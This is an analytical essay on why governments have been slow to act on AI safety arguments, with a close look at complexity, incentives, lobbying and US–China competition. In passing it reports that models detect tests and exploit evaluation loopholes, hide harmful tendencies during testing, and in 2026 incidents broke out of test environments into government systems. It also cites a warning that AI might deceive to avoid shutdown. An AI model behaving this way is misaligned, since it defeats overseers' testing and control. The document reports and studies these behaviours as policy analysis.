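# Why governments are slow to act on AI safety arguments: technical complexity and institutional incentives

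## What policy uptake means, and how far AI safety arguments have got

AI safety arguments are technical cases that advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm, above all by escaping human control or helping attackers kill large numbers of people. Academic researchers and some executives of AI companies make these arguments. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Few governments have responded with binding rules aimed at that danger.

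The complexity explanation is that policy is slow mainly because the arguments are hard to understand, explain or verify. The competing incentive explanation is that decision-makers lose more than they gain by acting, or that institutions let opponents block action. Some observers instead think governments are right to take their time.

### The argument in brief

Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The AI systems discussed here are instead produced by training, in which an automated procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well. An engineer can inspect all of those numbers and still be unable to say what the model will do in a situation that its training never covered.

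Developers cannot determine a system's aims by reading its code, or guarantee them. ("Aim" can simply mean the outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, without implying an inner life.) They test the system instead, but the tests have become less trustworthy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to produce, found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed before release.

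AI systems, meanwhile, are becoming more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI first found that this length was doubling every eight months, then by February 2026 that it was doubling in under five months, and improvement has been faster since.

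Together these points lead to the worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The argument about misuse applies even if AI systems have no harmful aims of their own, since a perfectly obedient model would also obey someone who wanted to build a weapon. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

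Critics seldom dispute the part about training, but they do dispute how far capability will rise and whether imperfect control will lead to catastrophe or to ordinary faults that engineers fix. Bengio and colleagues themselves consider a plateau before 2030 plausible, along with a dramatic acceleration. The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, show that control can lapse but not how bad a lapse could get.

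### From hearing to enforcing

Policy uptake is the process by which an argument reaches policymakers and comes to shape binding rules, spending or institutions. It has seven steps. A policymaker hears the argument, understands it, believes it, prioritizes it over other business and proposes a measure. A legislature then enacts the measure, and an agency enforces it.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher spends forty minutes explaining to Joan Tiller, a state senator on the commerce committee, why developers cannot guarantee what advanced models will do. According to the complexity explanation, no bill follows because Tiller either doesn't understand the argument or doesn't know whether to believe it. She may assume that a programmer could simply delete the bad instruction, and so not see why the problem is hard. Or she may understand the argument, then hear an equally credentialed professor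 call it science fiction and have no way to check which of them is right.

The incentive explanation assumes that the briefing went well. Tiller could repeat the argument to a colleague, and she thinks it is probably true. But she gives the matter no priority, because her constituents write to her about rents, a data centre is the largest new employer in her district, and preventing a catastrophe would not win her an election. Even if she does draft a bill, the committee chair may decline to schedule a hearing, or the governor may refuse to sign it. The bill would then be blocked between proposal and enactment, and another visit from the researcher would not change that.

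Researchers can test this difference. If complexity holds Tiller back, legislators who understand the argument better should act on it more often, and explaining it to them should change what they do. If incentives hold her back, a well-briefed legislature should act about as rarely as a confused one. But Tiller may fail to understand the argument because she has never had a reason to spend a weekend on it, in which case an incentive is what stops her at the understanding step. The step at which an argument stops is therefore some evidence about the cause, but well short of proof.

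Legislatures also take the steps out of order. Members vote for bills they have not understood because their party supports them. Miller's *Cyber security* recounts a House of Commons debate on a cyber security bill with a new clause about AI agents. Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her. Governments can also reverse uptake. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on it. The privacy group EPIC believes the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

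Policy researchers use the term *information deficit model* for the assumption that people fail to act on science because they lack knowledge, so explaining the science will lead them to act. It concerns the step from hearing an argument to believing it. The complexity explanation does not depend on this assumption, because more explaining may not help if nobody outside the field can verify the arguments.

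*Agenda-setting* is the process by which some problems get government attention and others do not. It determines whether a problem that officials believe in becomes a priority, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is a recent example. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times's view that AI seemed to be a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office in July 2026. By the start of December, he had pledged to take personal charge of the country's defence against AI risks. His government had expertise available throughout, since AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. In the intervening months, there was a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and AISI sent a letter explaining the growing dangers. The attack was a focusing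 event, meaning a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. It came so close to the letter that it is impossible to tell from this case which of them moved Burnham.

*Salience* is how much an issue weighs with people when nobody prompts them to think about it, and most polls about AI do not measure it. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", but the pollsters had raised the subject. An NBC exit poll from the November midterm elections comes somewhat closer to measuring salience because it asked about votes. More than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Because the question combined AI with data centres, the result does not show how many voters feared a catastrophic loss of control of AI and how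 many objected to a data centre nearby.

A *veto point* is a stage at which one person or body, such as a committee, a second chamber or a president, can stop a proposal. Each one adds a chance that a bill will fail before enactment. American state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, about one in nine, according to a trade association's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count includes AI bills of every kind, and most bills on most subjects fail, so the ratio is weak evidence about safety bills in particular.

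### Where the rules stood in December 2026

In the European Union, duties on providers of general-purpose AI models had applied since August 2025, and the European Commission had been able to fine those providers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In the United States, California had a law in force on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and New York's and Illinois's laws were to take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The White House accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 was still voluntary when AP described it on 4 December. Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI. The United Kingdom had no legislative framework for frontier AI, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for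 growth* (2026) noted in November, and ministers had not introduced a bill to create one.

Several AI policy developments between October and early December changed none of those entries. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the EU provisions that took effect on 2 December ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and end a grace period for marking synthetic content. These provisions do not concern catastrophic risk, and the amending law that introduced them also postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislatures can pass AI laws without taking the AI safety argument any further. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. In Washington, Representative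 Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on developers of the largest models, to narrow its preemption (its overriding of state laws on the same subject) so that stricter state laws would survive.

Britain is the hardest case to classify. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and water. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their models. Miller, a security firm's chief technology officer, reads it as a power to gather information after people have lost oversight or control of an AI agent and an incident has followed. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* is closer to Miller's account and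 reports that secondary legislation will follow. The bill was not yet law on 1 December, when the government was still promising to pass it. Burnham's larger proposal was an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wants to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Yet uptake covers spending and institutions as well as rules, and Britain has made substantial progress on the first two. It has AISI, and the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. But developers cooperate with AISI by choice, and it cannot compel them to hand over a model before release or to disclose an incident. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports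 that the parliamentary committee wants such a bill in the next session and a separate regulator with power to pause dangerous training.

Binding rules also differ in how strongly they can be enforced. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). New York relies on disclosure, requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer covered. Even in the EU, enforcement has only just begun, with the AI Office sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according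 to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Slow compared with what?

Whether this record is slow depends on what it is compared with, and the obvious comparison is the pace of the technology. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect a year before the power to fine anyone for breaching them. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone doubles every five months, it grows more than fivefold in that time. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, made the same point when he said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in opposing a proposed three-year bar on state rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

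Nearly every government is slow by this measure, and would be under almost any constitution, so it is a poor way to compare governments. Task length also measures capability, and danger only indirectly. And a fast-moving technology may need different rules more than it needs quicker ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws on that ground, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

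Counting from the first AI Safety Summit, governments have acted faster on AI than they did on tobacco, which took them decades. World leaders held the summit at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. The EU's duties on general-purpose models applied 21 months later and California's law 26 months later. But researchers were writing about loss of control long before the summit, and counting from that earlier work makes the response look slower.

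The remaining standard is what the evidence warrants, and someone who uses it may deny that governments have been slow. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. On this view, a government could have been right to hold back in 2023 and wrong to do so in 2026, even if its laws were the same in both years. The case for waiting also assumes that better evidence will arrive in time. Models that behave differently when they are being tested weaken that assumption, because the clearest evidence of a dangerous capability might then come from an accident.

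## The case that the arguments are too hard to convey

Supporters of the complexity explanation think few policymakers have understood the AI safety argument well enough to weigh it and reject it. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He considers this the main reason they are not worried. He runs CeSIA, a think tank that briefs politicians and officials on the subject, so he has first-hand experience of such conversations. He also has a stake in his conclusion that an extra hour of advocacy now does more good than an extra hour of research, and he asks readers to discount his claims accordingly.

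### How many policymakers believe it

Segerie uses "political will" to mean something closer to belief than to incentives. He places policymakers on a scale. At Level 0, a person knows that serious people see a big problem. At Level 1, she is convinced that AI threatens humanity's survival. At Level 2, she pushes for measures against it, and at Level 3, she keeps pushing even when she has to give something up or becomes isolated. He guesses that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums have not reached Level 0.

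By July 2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work). Segerie puts those discussions at Level 0 or 1, gives no figure for Level 2, and counts roughly three members at Level 3. The total was a handful in early 2023, and he says it has doubled about every five and a half months. But if a handful means five, the total doubled only three times in forty months, or about once every thirteen months. The faster rate may hold for a shorter, more recent period.

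A count of public statements also leaves out members who agree in private. One reader proposed an eight-rung ladder, which Segerie accepted, that separates private concern from concern on the public record. A member who agrees but keeps quiet may well have political reasons, yet she would be missing from the count just like a colleague who had never heard the argument. Levels 2 and 3 describe conduct, so a senator could be fully convinced and stay at Level 1 because moving to Level 2 would lose her votes.

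Segerie also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva of governments, technology companies, academics and civil society (Kawamori, 2026, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). His exact-word search found "takeover" in one submission. A reader then had an AI model check every submission for the idea instead of the word, and got a much higher figure. Segerie replied that very few of the submissions went as far as extinction, the disempowerment of humanity or a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that nobody could control.

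| Subject | Method | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | Word search | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | Word search | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | Word search | 15 | 1% |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | Word search | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | Word search | 1 | 0.1% |
| Loss of control or similar | AI model read all submissions | 108 | 7% |
| Extinction, disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence | AI-assisted reading of 64 selected submissions | About 9 | 0.6% |

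The figure of 108 is the better guide to how many organisations have encountered the argument, because a writer can describe the danger without using the word "takeover". The African Union, for example, warned that AI might use deception to appear safe and avoid being shut down. Organisations that don't mention the danger may also know about it. CCG and GNI (2026), two organisations that work on technology and rights, knew of frontier risks but asked the UN to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy.

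Some organisations don't mention the dangers of AI because they expect readers to doubt them. Segerie recalls a joint submission by about ten civil society groups to an international consultation. Most of the groups had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, but the submission named no risks, because its drafters feared that officials would dismiss the whole letter if it named one they doubted. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

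### Why the argument is hard to pass on

The loss-of-control argument has many steps, and most are new to the listener. Segerie lists five ideas he wants a policymaker to hold: AI that outperforms people across the board is possible, it may be only years away, companies cannot reliably control it, AI that improves AI would speed everything up, and nobody else is handling the problem. Suppose Joan Tiller, the state senator, finds each idea 80 per cent likely and treats them as independent. She will then think there is about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) that all five are true. At 60 per cent each, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, so she can find every idea more likely than not and still be unconvinced by the whole argument.

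The sum makes the argument look weaker than it is, because the claims support one another, and even an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe would be alarming. But Tiller has to follow every step to arrive at any number, and she may know little about AI to begin with. In May and June 2023 a researcher who writes as Orpheus, then working with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, reports that staffers were grateful to have someone explain how many companies were building frontier AI and what a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is. Vocabulary is another obstacle. "Alignment" is the field's word for making an AI system behave as people intend, but Segerie found that the speakers at a French Senate seminar all meant different things by it.

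If AI safety arguments are hard to convey because they have too many unfamiliar steps, shorter arguments should persuade more people, and some evidence suggests they do. One of Segerie's readers, who has worked around Washington politics, could not name anyone who had persuaded a political operator of the full loss-of-control argument, but he or she had persuaded someone that terrorists with an unsafe model might make a virus that kills millions. That argument needs only one new idea, because everyone already believes in terrorists and viruses. The G7 countries' ministerial declaration in 2026 likewise covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control. Another reader, a professional policy advocate, described a randomised trial by Social Change Lab that tested messages about eleven AI harms on about 3,500 people. Messages about extinction resonated least. People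 who read about AI-enabled warfare became more worried about extinction than people who read about extinction, perhaps because warfare gave them a mechanism they could picture.

The harm has also never happened on the scale claimed. *Human Proof Our Global Governance System*, a United Nations University paper, describes the availability heuristic, the habit of estimating a risk from one's own experience. After Covid-19, a minister can imagine another pandemic, but she has no memory of a loss of control of AI, so she will tend to underestimate that danger even after a good briefing.

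A politician's own experience of AI may make the arguments harder to believe. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a few years ago, AI looked about as momentous as a new consumer app or cryptocurrency to anyone judging by what it could do at the time. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in an image. A politician who has watched a chatbot fail at something a child can do will find it odd to hear that the same technology might escape human control. It is also hard to judge how fast AI is improving from its performance at one moment, much as people misjudge how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere.

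Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, calls this work "eschatological" policy, because many people who do it believe that AI could end the world. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shares much of their concern but thinks they often miss "how completely crazy they sound". He imagines a senior policymaker who thinks about a land war in Europe over coffee, worries about inflation over breakfast, and then reads a classified briefing on seventeen groups planning attacks. Next, an earnest young person with a PhD tells her that something like a god is coming within two years and everyone will die unless she makes it her priority.

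Yet many of the staffers whom Orpheus met in 2023 said they could see how AI might threaten global security, and some were already worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", after the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Orpheus had expected them to call extinction science fiction. However, staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, as Orpheus notes, and most of these were fairly junior. Orpheus also rarely stressed loss of control, presenting it as one of several threats, so the meetings hardly tested the hardest version of the argument.

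The meetings do show that concern often did not lead to action. Staffers seemed genuinely worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that somebody else was. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's, and Orpheus counted only about four staffers who cared a great deal and were well placed to help a bill advance. Staffers had around a hundred other priorities. Difficulty alone does not explain why people who accepted the conclusion did not act on it.

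Ideas can also stop sounding crazy quickly. In a discussion of Clark's essay that Noosphere89 opened with *Difficulties of Eschatological policy making* (2025), Seth Herd pointed out that staying at home to avoid Covid went from a crazy idea to the default in about two weeks. But by then people could see the disease spreading, and an argument about a future danger doesn't have that kind of visible evidence to support it.

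Even a policymaker who follows every step and does not find the conclusion absurd will meet experts who reject it. Clark's policymaker consults widely. Some people tell her that AI is mostly hype, others that it is very important and the government should leave it alone, and others that it will probably kill everyone. Each group thinks the others are starting from the wrong assumptions. Like Tiller, she cannot choose between them by their credentials. Estimates within one camp can also shift considerably. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45 per cent to about 7 per cent. According to Segerie, he has since raised his estimate of the risk under such an agreement to about 19 per cent.

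Clark thinks that lack of understanding is only part of the problem. To learn about AI at all, the policymaker must give more work to overstretched staff, who cannot stop helping her constituents with their medical problems. If she restricts chip exports, she angers a large industry. If she passes a law, she uses up political capital building a coalition, and her opponents spend years looking for faults in the result. Even if she succeeds, all she can point to is having prevented something that most people had never heard of. These obstacles would remain even if she understood the subject perfectly.

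### Hard to explain, or uncertain

Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, said in 2023 that the most advanced AI systems had "freaked" him out, and he called for regulation. A year later he was co-chair of the House AI task force and had become more cautious about regulation. He told Politico that perhaps people should be scared of frontier models, but that fear alone was not enough for a bill, and he wanted to know which specific harm a law was supposed to prevent. Technology companies had meanwhile been lobbying Congress against strict rules, which may have influenced him. But his question is reasonable, since a bill has to forbid or require something in particular.

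Advocates could have given Lieu a specific answer about misuse, such as that a novice might make a pathogen with a model's help. They could be less specific about loss of control. Amodei concedes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and that this made good policy hard to design "even if there had been the will to act". An explanation could therefore have met only part of Lieu's request, because the rest required knowledge that nobody had.

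Whether a claim is hard to explain and whether it is uncertain are separate problems. Researchers have good evidence that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, but a newcomer needs some time to understand what that means and why it matters. By contrast, anyone can understand the claim that AI will do most programmers' jobs by 2030, but nobody knows whether it is true.

The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe is a problem of uncertainty, because AI capabilities change faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence of their effects. It is most severe for risks with the least evidence. Researchers have robust evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities. Loss of control was still one of these dangers in February 2026, when Bengio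 and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it.

The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), calls the probability of loss of control "particularly contested", partly because the evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate. It also explains why waiting is riskier here than elsewhere. If progress is extremely fast and AI systems commonly hide harmful tendencies during tests, there may be too little time for the necessary technical research and new institutions once the danger is clear. But preparation takes resources, and the danger may never arrive.

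*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests acting on some risks and waiting on others. Capabilities do not usually jump when inputs such as computing power grow steadily, so developers can defer work on a risk until they know more about the capabilities behind it, as long as someone notices those capabilities in time.

If a legislator does not understand an established finding, she needs a better explanation, probably more than once. The campaign group ControlAI has tried this by briefing legislators. Segerie argues that single conversations achieve almost nothing, and cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. Ministers' advisers differ from the voters in the study, so the figure is only a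 loose guide, but it suggests why one good briefing might have little effect.

Repeating the arguments will not help where scientists themselves do not know the answers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments should first make rules that help people identify and study the risks. They set out 15 such goals and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do substantially more. On this view, uncertainty is a reason to pass laws that produce evidence, such as New York's requirement to report critical incidents, which adds to what regulators know. Amodei says Anthropic backed state transparency laws for the same reason, and by June 2026 he thought the evidence was strong enough for mandatory testing.

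*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) goes further and proposes that regulators sometimes act on interim results, such as early findings from testers who try to make a model misbehave, because the harm from delay can multiply while the burden of acting early usually just adds up. For example, if a danger doubles every month, it is 64 times as great after six months of delay, whereas six months of safeguards at a constant monthly cost are six times as expensive as one month. This comparison favours early action only if the danger compounds like this, which is part of what the experts dispute.

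### When trust in experts fails

Technical difficulty alone does not stop legislation. Legislators often pass laws on subjects they have not mastered, including drug safety and tax. A legislator voting on a drug safety bill does not need to know how to read a clinical trial, because she can rely on doctors, committee staff and a regulator to whom the manufacturer must prove its case.

This kind of trust works best when experts agree on what would settle a dispute. Doctors may argue about a drug, but they largely agree on what sort of trial would show who is right, and the results come soon enough for people to learn whose judgement is good. Nobody can run such a trial for human extinction, so one forecaster may put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 40, and years may pass without an event that shows either to be wrong.

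Trust also depends on experts who have no stake in the answer, but many of the people who know most about AI work for the companies that a law would regulate. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* (2024), academics say that members of Congress listen more readily to well-known technology companies than to impartial experts. Universities and non-profits struggle to keep up with the companies, which can afford the best equipment and do the most advanced work. Clark describes the same imbalance in negotiations over voluntary commitments, where the companies have far more people than the government and all the best information. A legislator may suspect a company of playing down a danger to avoid regulation, or of exaggerating its models' power to impress customers, but have no independent way to check.

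But legislators can act before the experts' dispute is settled. Amodei proposes a system based on American aviation regulation, in which qualified third parties would test the most powerful models and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. To vote for it, a member of Congress would need to believe only that the danger is plausible enough to be worth checking, which is much easier than mastering the argument. Complexity therefore better explains why legislators hesitate over what safety rules should require than why they have not appointed anyone to assess the danger.

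Some measures need little explanation. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences, which would hinder anyone who used AI to design a pathogen. Screening is relatively inexpensive, and the American government's own AI Action Plan includes it. Yet it was still not mandatory in July 2026, as Segerie himself complains, and the difficulty of the idea is unlikely to explain the delay.

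## The case that incentives and institutions block action

DNA screening is easy to understand, yet legislators have not required it. According to the incentive explanation, AI safety rules in general face the same kind of obstacle, and understanding the danger better would not remove it.

### Why companies organise and citizens don't

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson disputed the assumption that people with a common interest will work together to advance it. If a campaign wins something for everyone, people who took no part benefit too, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Olson thought this held even when the whole group agreed on what it wanted and how to get it. Everyone in a country could therefore agree that AI needs safety rules without forming a movement to demand them.

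Suppose a law would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and spare each of 340 million Americans an expected loss of $50 (the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability). The public would gain $17 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. Suppose also that either side can shift the chance of passage by 10 percentage points by spending $20 million on lobbying. A company that pays the $20 million avoids an expected loss of $100 million, so it should pay even if the other four contribute nothing.

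A citizen who gives $20 to the campaign for the law covers a millionth of the campaign's cost and raises the chance of passage by one in ten million. That increase is worth about a two-thousandth of a cent to her. Even if the law were certain to save her life, which she valued at $10 million, the increase would be worth only $1.

Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, explains that each member has less incentive to act for a group as the group grows. A member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million. Small groups can also bargain, because each member notices whether the others are contributing. The lobbies of Olson's day fit this pattern, as 153 of 421 American trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members.

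Large groups do organise if they can offer members something that outsiders cannot get. The American Medical Association gave doctors technical journals and help with malpractice suits, and Olson thought its political power was a by-product of those services. AI safety campaigners have little of this kind to offer, since preventing a catastrophe would protect non-members as well as members.

But the argument assumes that people act only in their own interest. Giving $20 brings the citizen almost no benefit but is worth about $1,700 to the country as a whole, so she would give it if she cared about a stranger's dollar a little more than 1 per cent as much as her own. Olson accepted that altruists might act together but thought this usually had no practical importance, and he admitted that his theory was of little use for studying philanthropic groups. Many organisations that campaign on AI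 risk are philanthropic. If mild generosity is enough to sustain them, the shortage of public pressure may be due less to selfishness than to doubt that the law would prevent much harm.

The five companies may not stay united either. Anthropic has called for mandatory testing, and a company that already tests its models carefully may welcome a law that makes its rivals do the same. Olson also warned against treating business as a single lobby. An industry with few firms has disproportionate power over matters specific to that industry, but business as a whole is a large group and, like other large groups, is hard to organise. The thousands of banks and shops that might suffer from an AI-assisted cyberattack would find it almost as hard to organise as their customers would.

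In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues explain why companies may not take enough care on their own to make rules unnecessary. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who neither make nor buy it, so a developer does not suffer all the consequences of its carelessness. Courts may not correct this, because victims struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Bengio and colleagues conclude that misaligned incentives and coordination difficulties "persist even when evidence is available". This is their judgement, and they do not measure how much of the delay comes from incentives and how much from missing evidence.

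### What a politician gains by acting

Even without a lobby against her, a politician may have little to gain from preventing a disaster that would probably have happened after she left office. Take Joan Tiller, the state senator, two years before her next election. Supporting a safety law will cost her C points of the vote, perhaps because the owner of the new data centre campaigns against her, and will win her G points from voters who like the law. There is a chance p of a disaster before the election, which would cost her B points, and the law would remove a fraction r of that chance. If she cares only about votes, she should support the law when

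p × r × B + G > C

Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent before the election, and the law would halve it. Tiller would lose 30 points if a disaster happened. If she acted, she would gain 0.2 points from the law's supporters and lose 2 from its opponents. The left side is then 0.04 × 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 = 0.8, well below 2, so she does nothing.

These figures are invented, but they show why full understanding need not change the result. If Tiller had first put the chance of a disaster before the election at 0.5 per cent, the left side would have been about 0.3. If an excellent briefing had then raised her estimate to the correct 4 per cent, she would still have done nothing, because she would act only if she thought the chance was above 12 per cent.

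The public is exposed to the same risk for much longer. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in thirty years is about 45 per cent, and the law would reduce it to about 26 per cent. Longer terms would bring a politician's interests closer to the public's, though perhaps not close enough. A newly elected US senator faces about an 11 per cent chance of a disaster during a six-year term, which is just below the threshold.

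Tiller's position may be even weaker than this. Her vote is unlikely to decide whether the bill passes, but supporting it hurts her either way. She also gets little credit if the law works, because voters tend to reward preparedness too little.

If enough voters demand the law, however, G alone can exceed C, and Tiller will support it without thinking about disaster. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this case for electoral pressure, arguing that Congress does not reliably pass even popular laws unless inaction threatens its members' re-election. Marijuana is still illegal under federal law, although majorities of Americans have supported legalising it since 2013. The embargo on Cuba also remains in place, although more Americans have favoured ending it than keeping it since 1999.

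Neither of those policies involves a hidden danger, so they show only that popularity is not enough. The post's third example, asbestos, is closer to AI. People had long known that asbestos causes cancer, yet Congress did not give the Environmental Protection Agency full authority to regulate it until 2016, and the agency did not ban chrysotile, a common type, until 2024. Ignorance of the science cannot explain that delay. However, asbestos already had an industry and many uses before the bans, whereas some AI safety rules would apply to models that nobody has built yet.

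The post is not a neutral source, because it promotes a presidential campaign by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. One reader objected that a 10 per cent chance of persuading whichever mainstream candidate wins is better than a 1 per cent chance of electing an outsider. The author replied that campaigners can do both, and that politicians cannot be persuaded until a candidacy shows them that voters care. The second claim assumes that explaining the arguments to politicians would achieve little without electoral pressure, which is the point in dispute.

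### The race with China

A government may also put off AI safety measures because it expects a rival to go ahead without them. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that would slow it, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that writing on AI risk describes such problems thoroughly but lacks a formal analysis of why coordination fails.

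Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each scores 0. A country that races alone gains 10 from being ahead, and the other loses 10 from being behind. If both race, neither gets ahead. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 100, whichever of them causes it.

In the lower-risk version, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if one country races and 8 per cent if both do. In the higher-risk version, the chances are 15 and 20 per cent. The American scores are as follows, and China's are the mirror image.

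| Choices | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| US races, China restrains | +5 | −5 |
| Both race | −8 | −20 |
| US restrains, China races | −15 | −25 |

The lower-risk game is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up at −8 when mutual restraint would have given them 0. A promise to restrain would do little to prevent this, because each side would gain by breaking it. The two governments would need some way to detect and punish cheating.

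The higher-risk game is an assurance game, in which each country wants to hold back if it is confident the other will too. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections help in this game even without punishments, since neither side wants to race if the other holds back.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the chance of catastrophe from a single racing country passes 10 per cent, because the expected harm then outweighs the benefit of being ahead. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the threshold would be 1 per cent. If the danger is high enough, rivalry may no longer be a reason to race. For example, if one racing country created a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and two created a 30 per cent chance, the United States would do better to hold back even while China raced.

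It therefore matters a great deal what each government believes about the risk, and also what it thinks the other believes. Suppose American leaders correctly believe they are in the higher-risk version but think Chinese leaders believe in the lower-risk one. The Americans will expect China to race, and even though they understand the risk perfectly, their best reply is to race too, which gives them −20 instead of −25.

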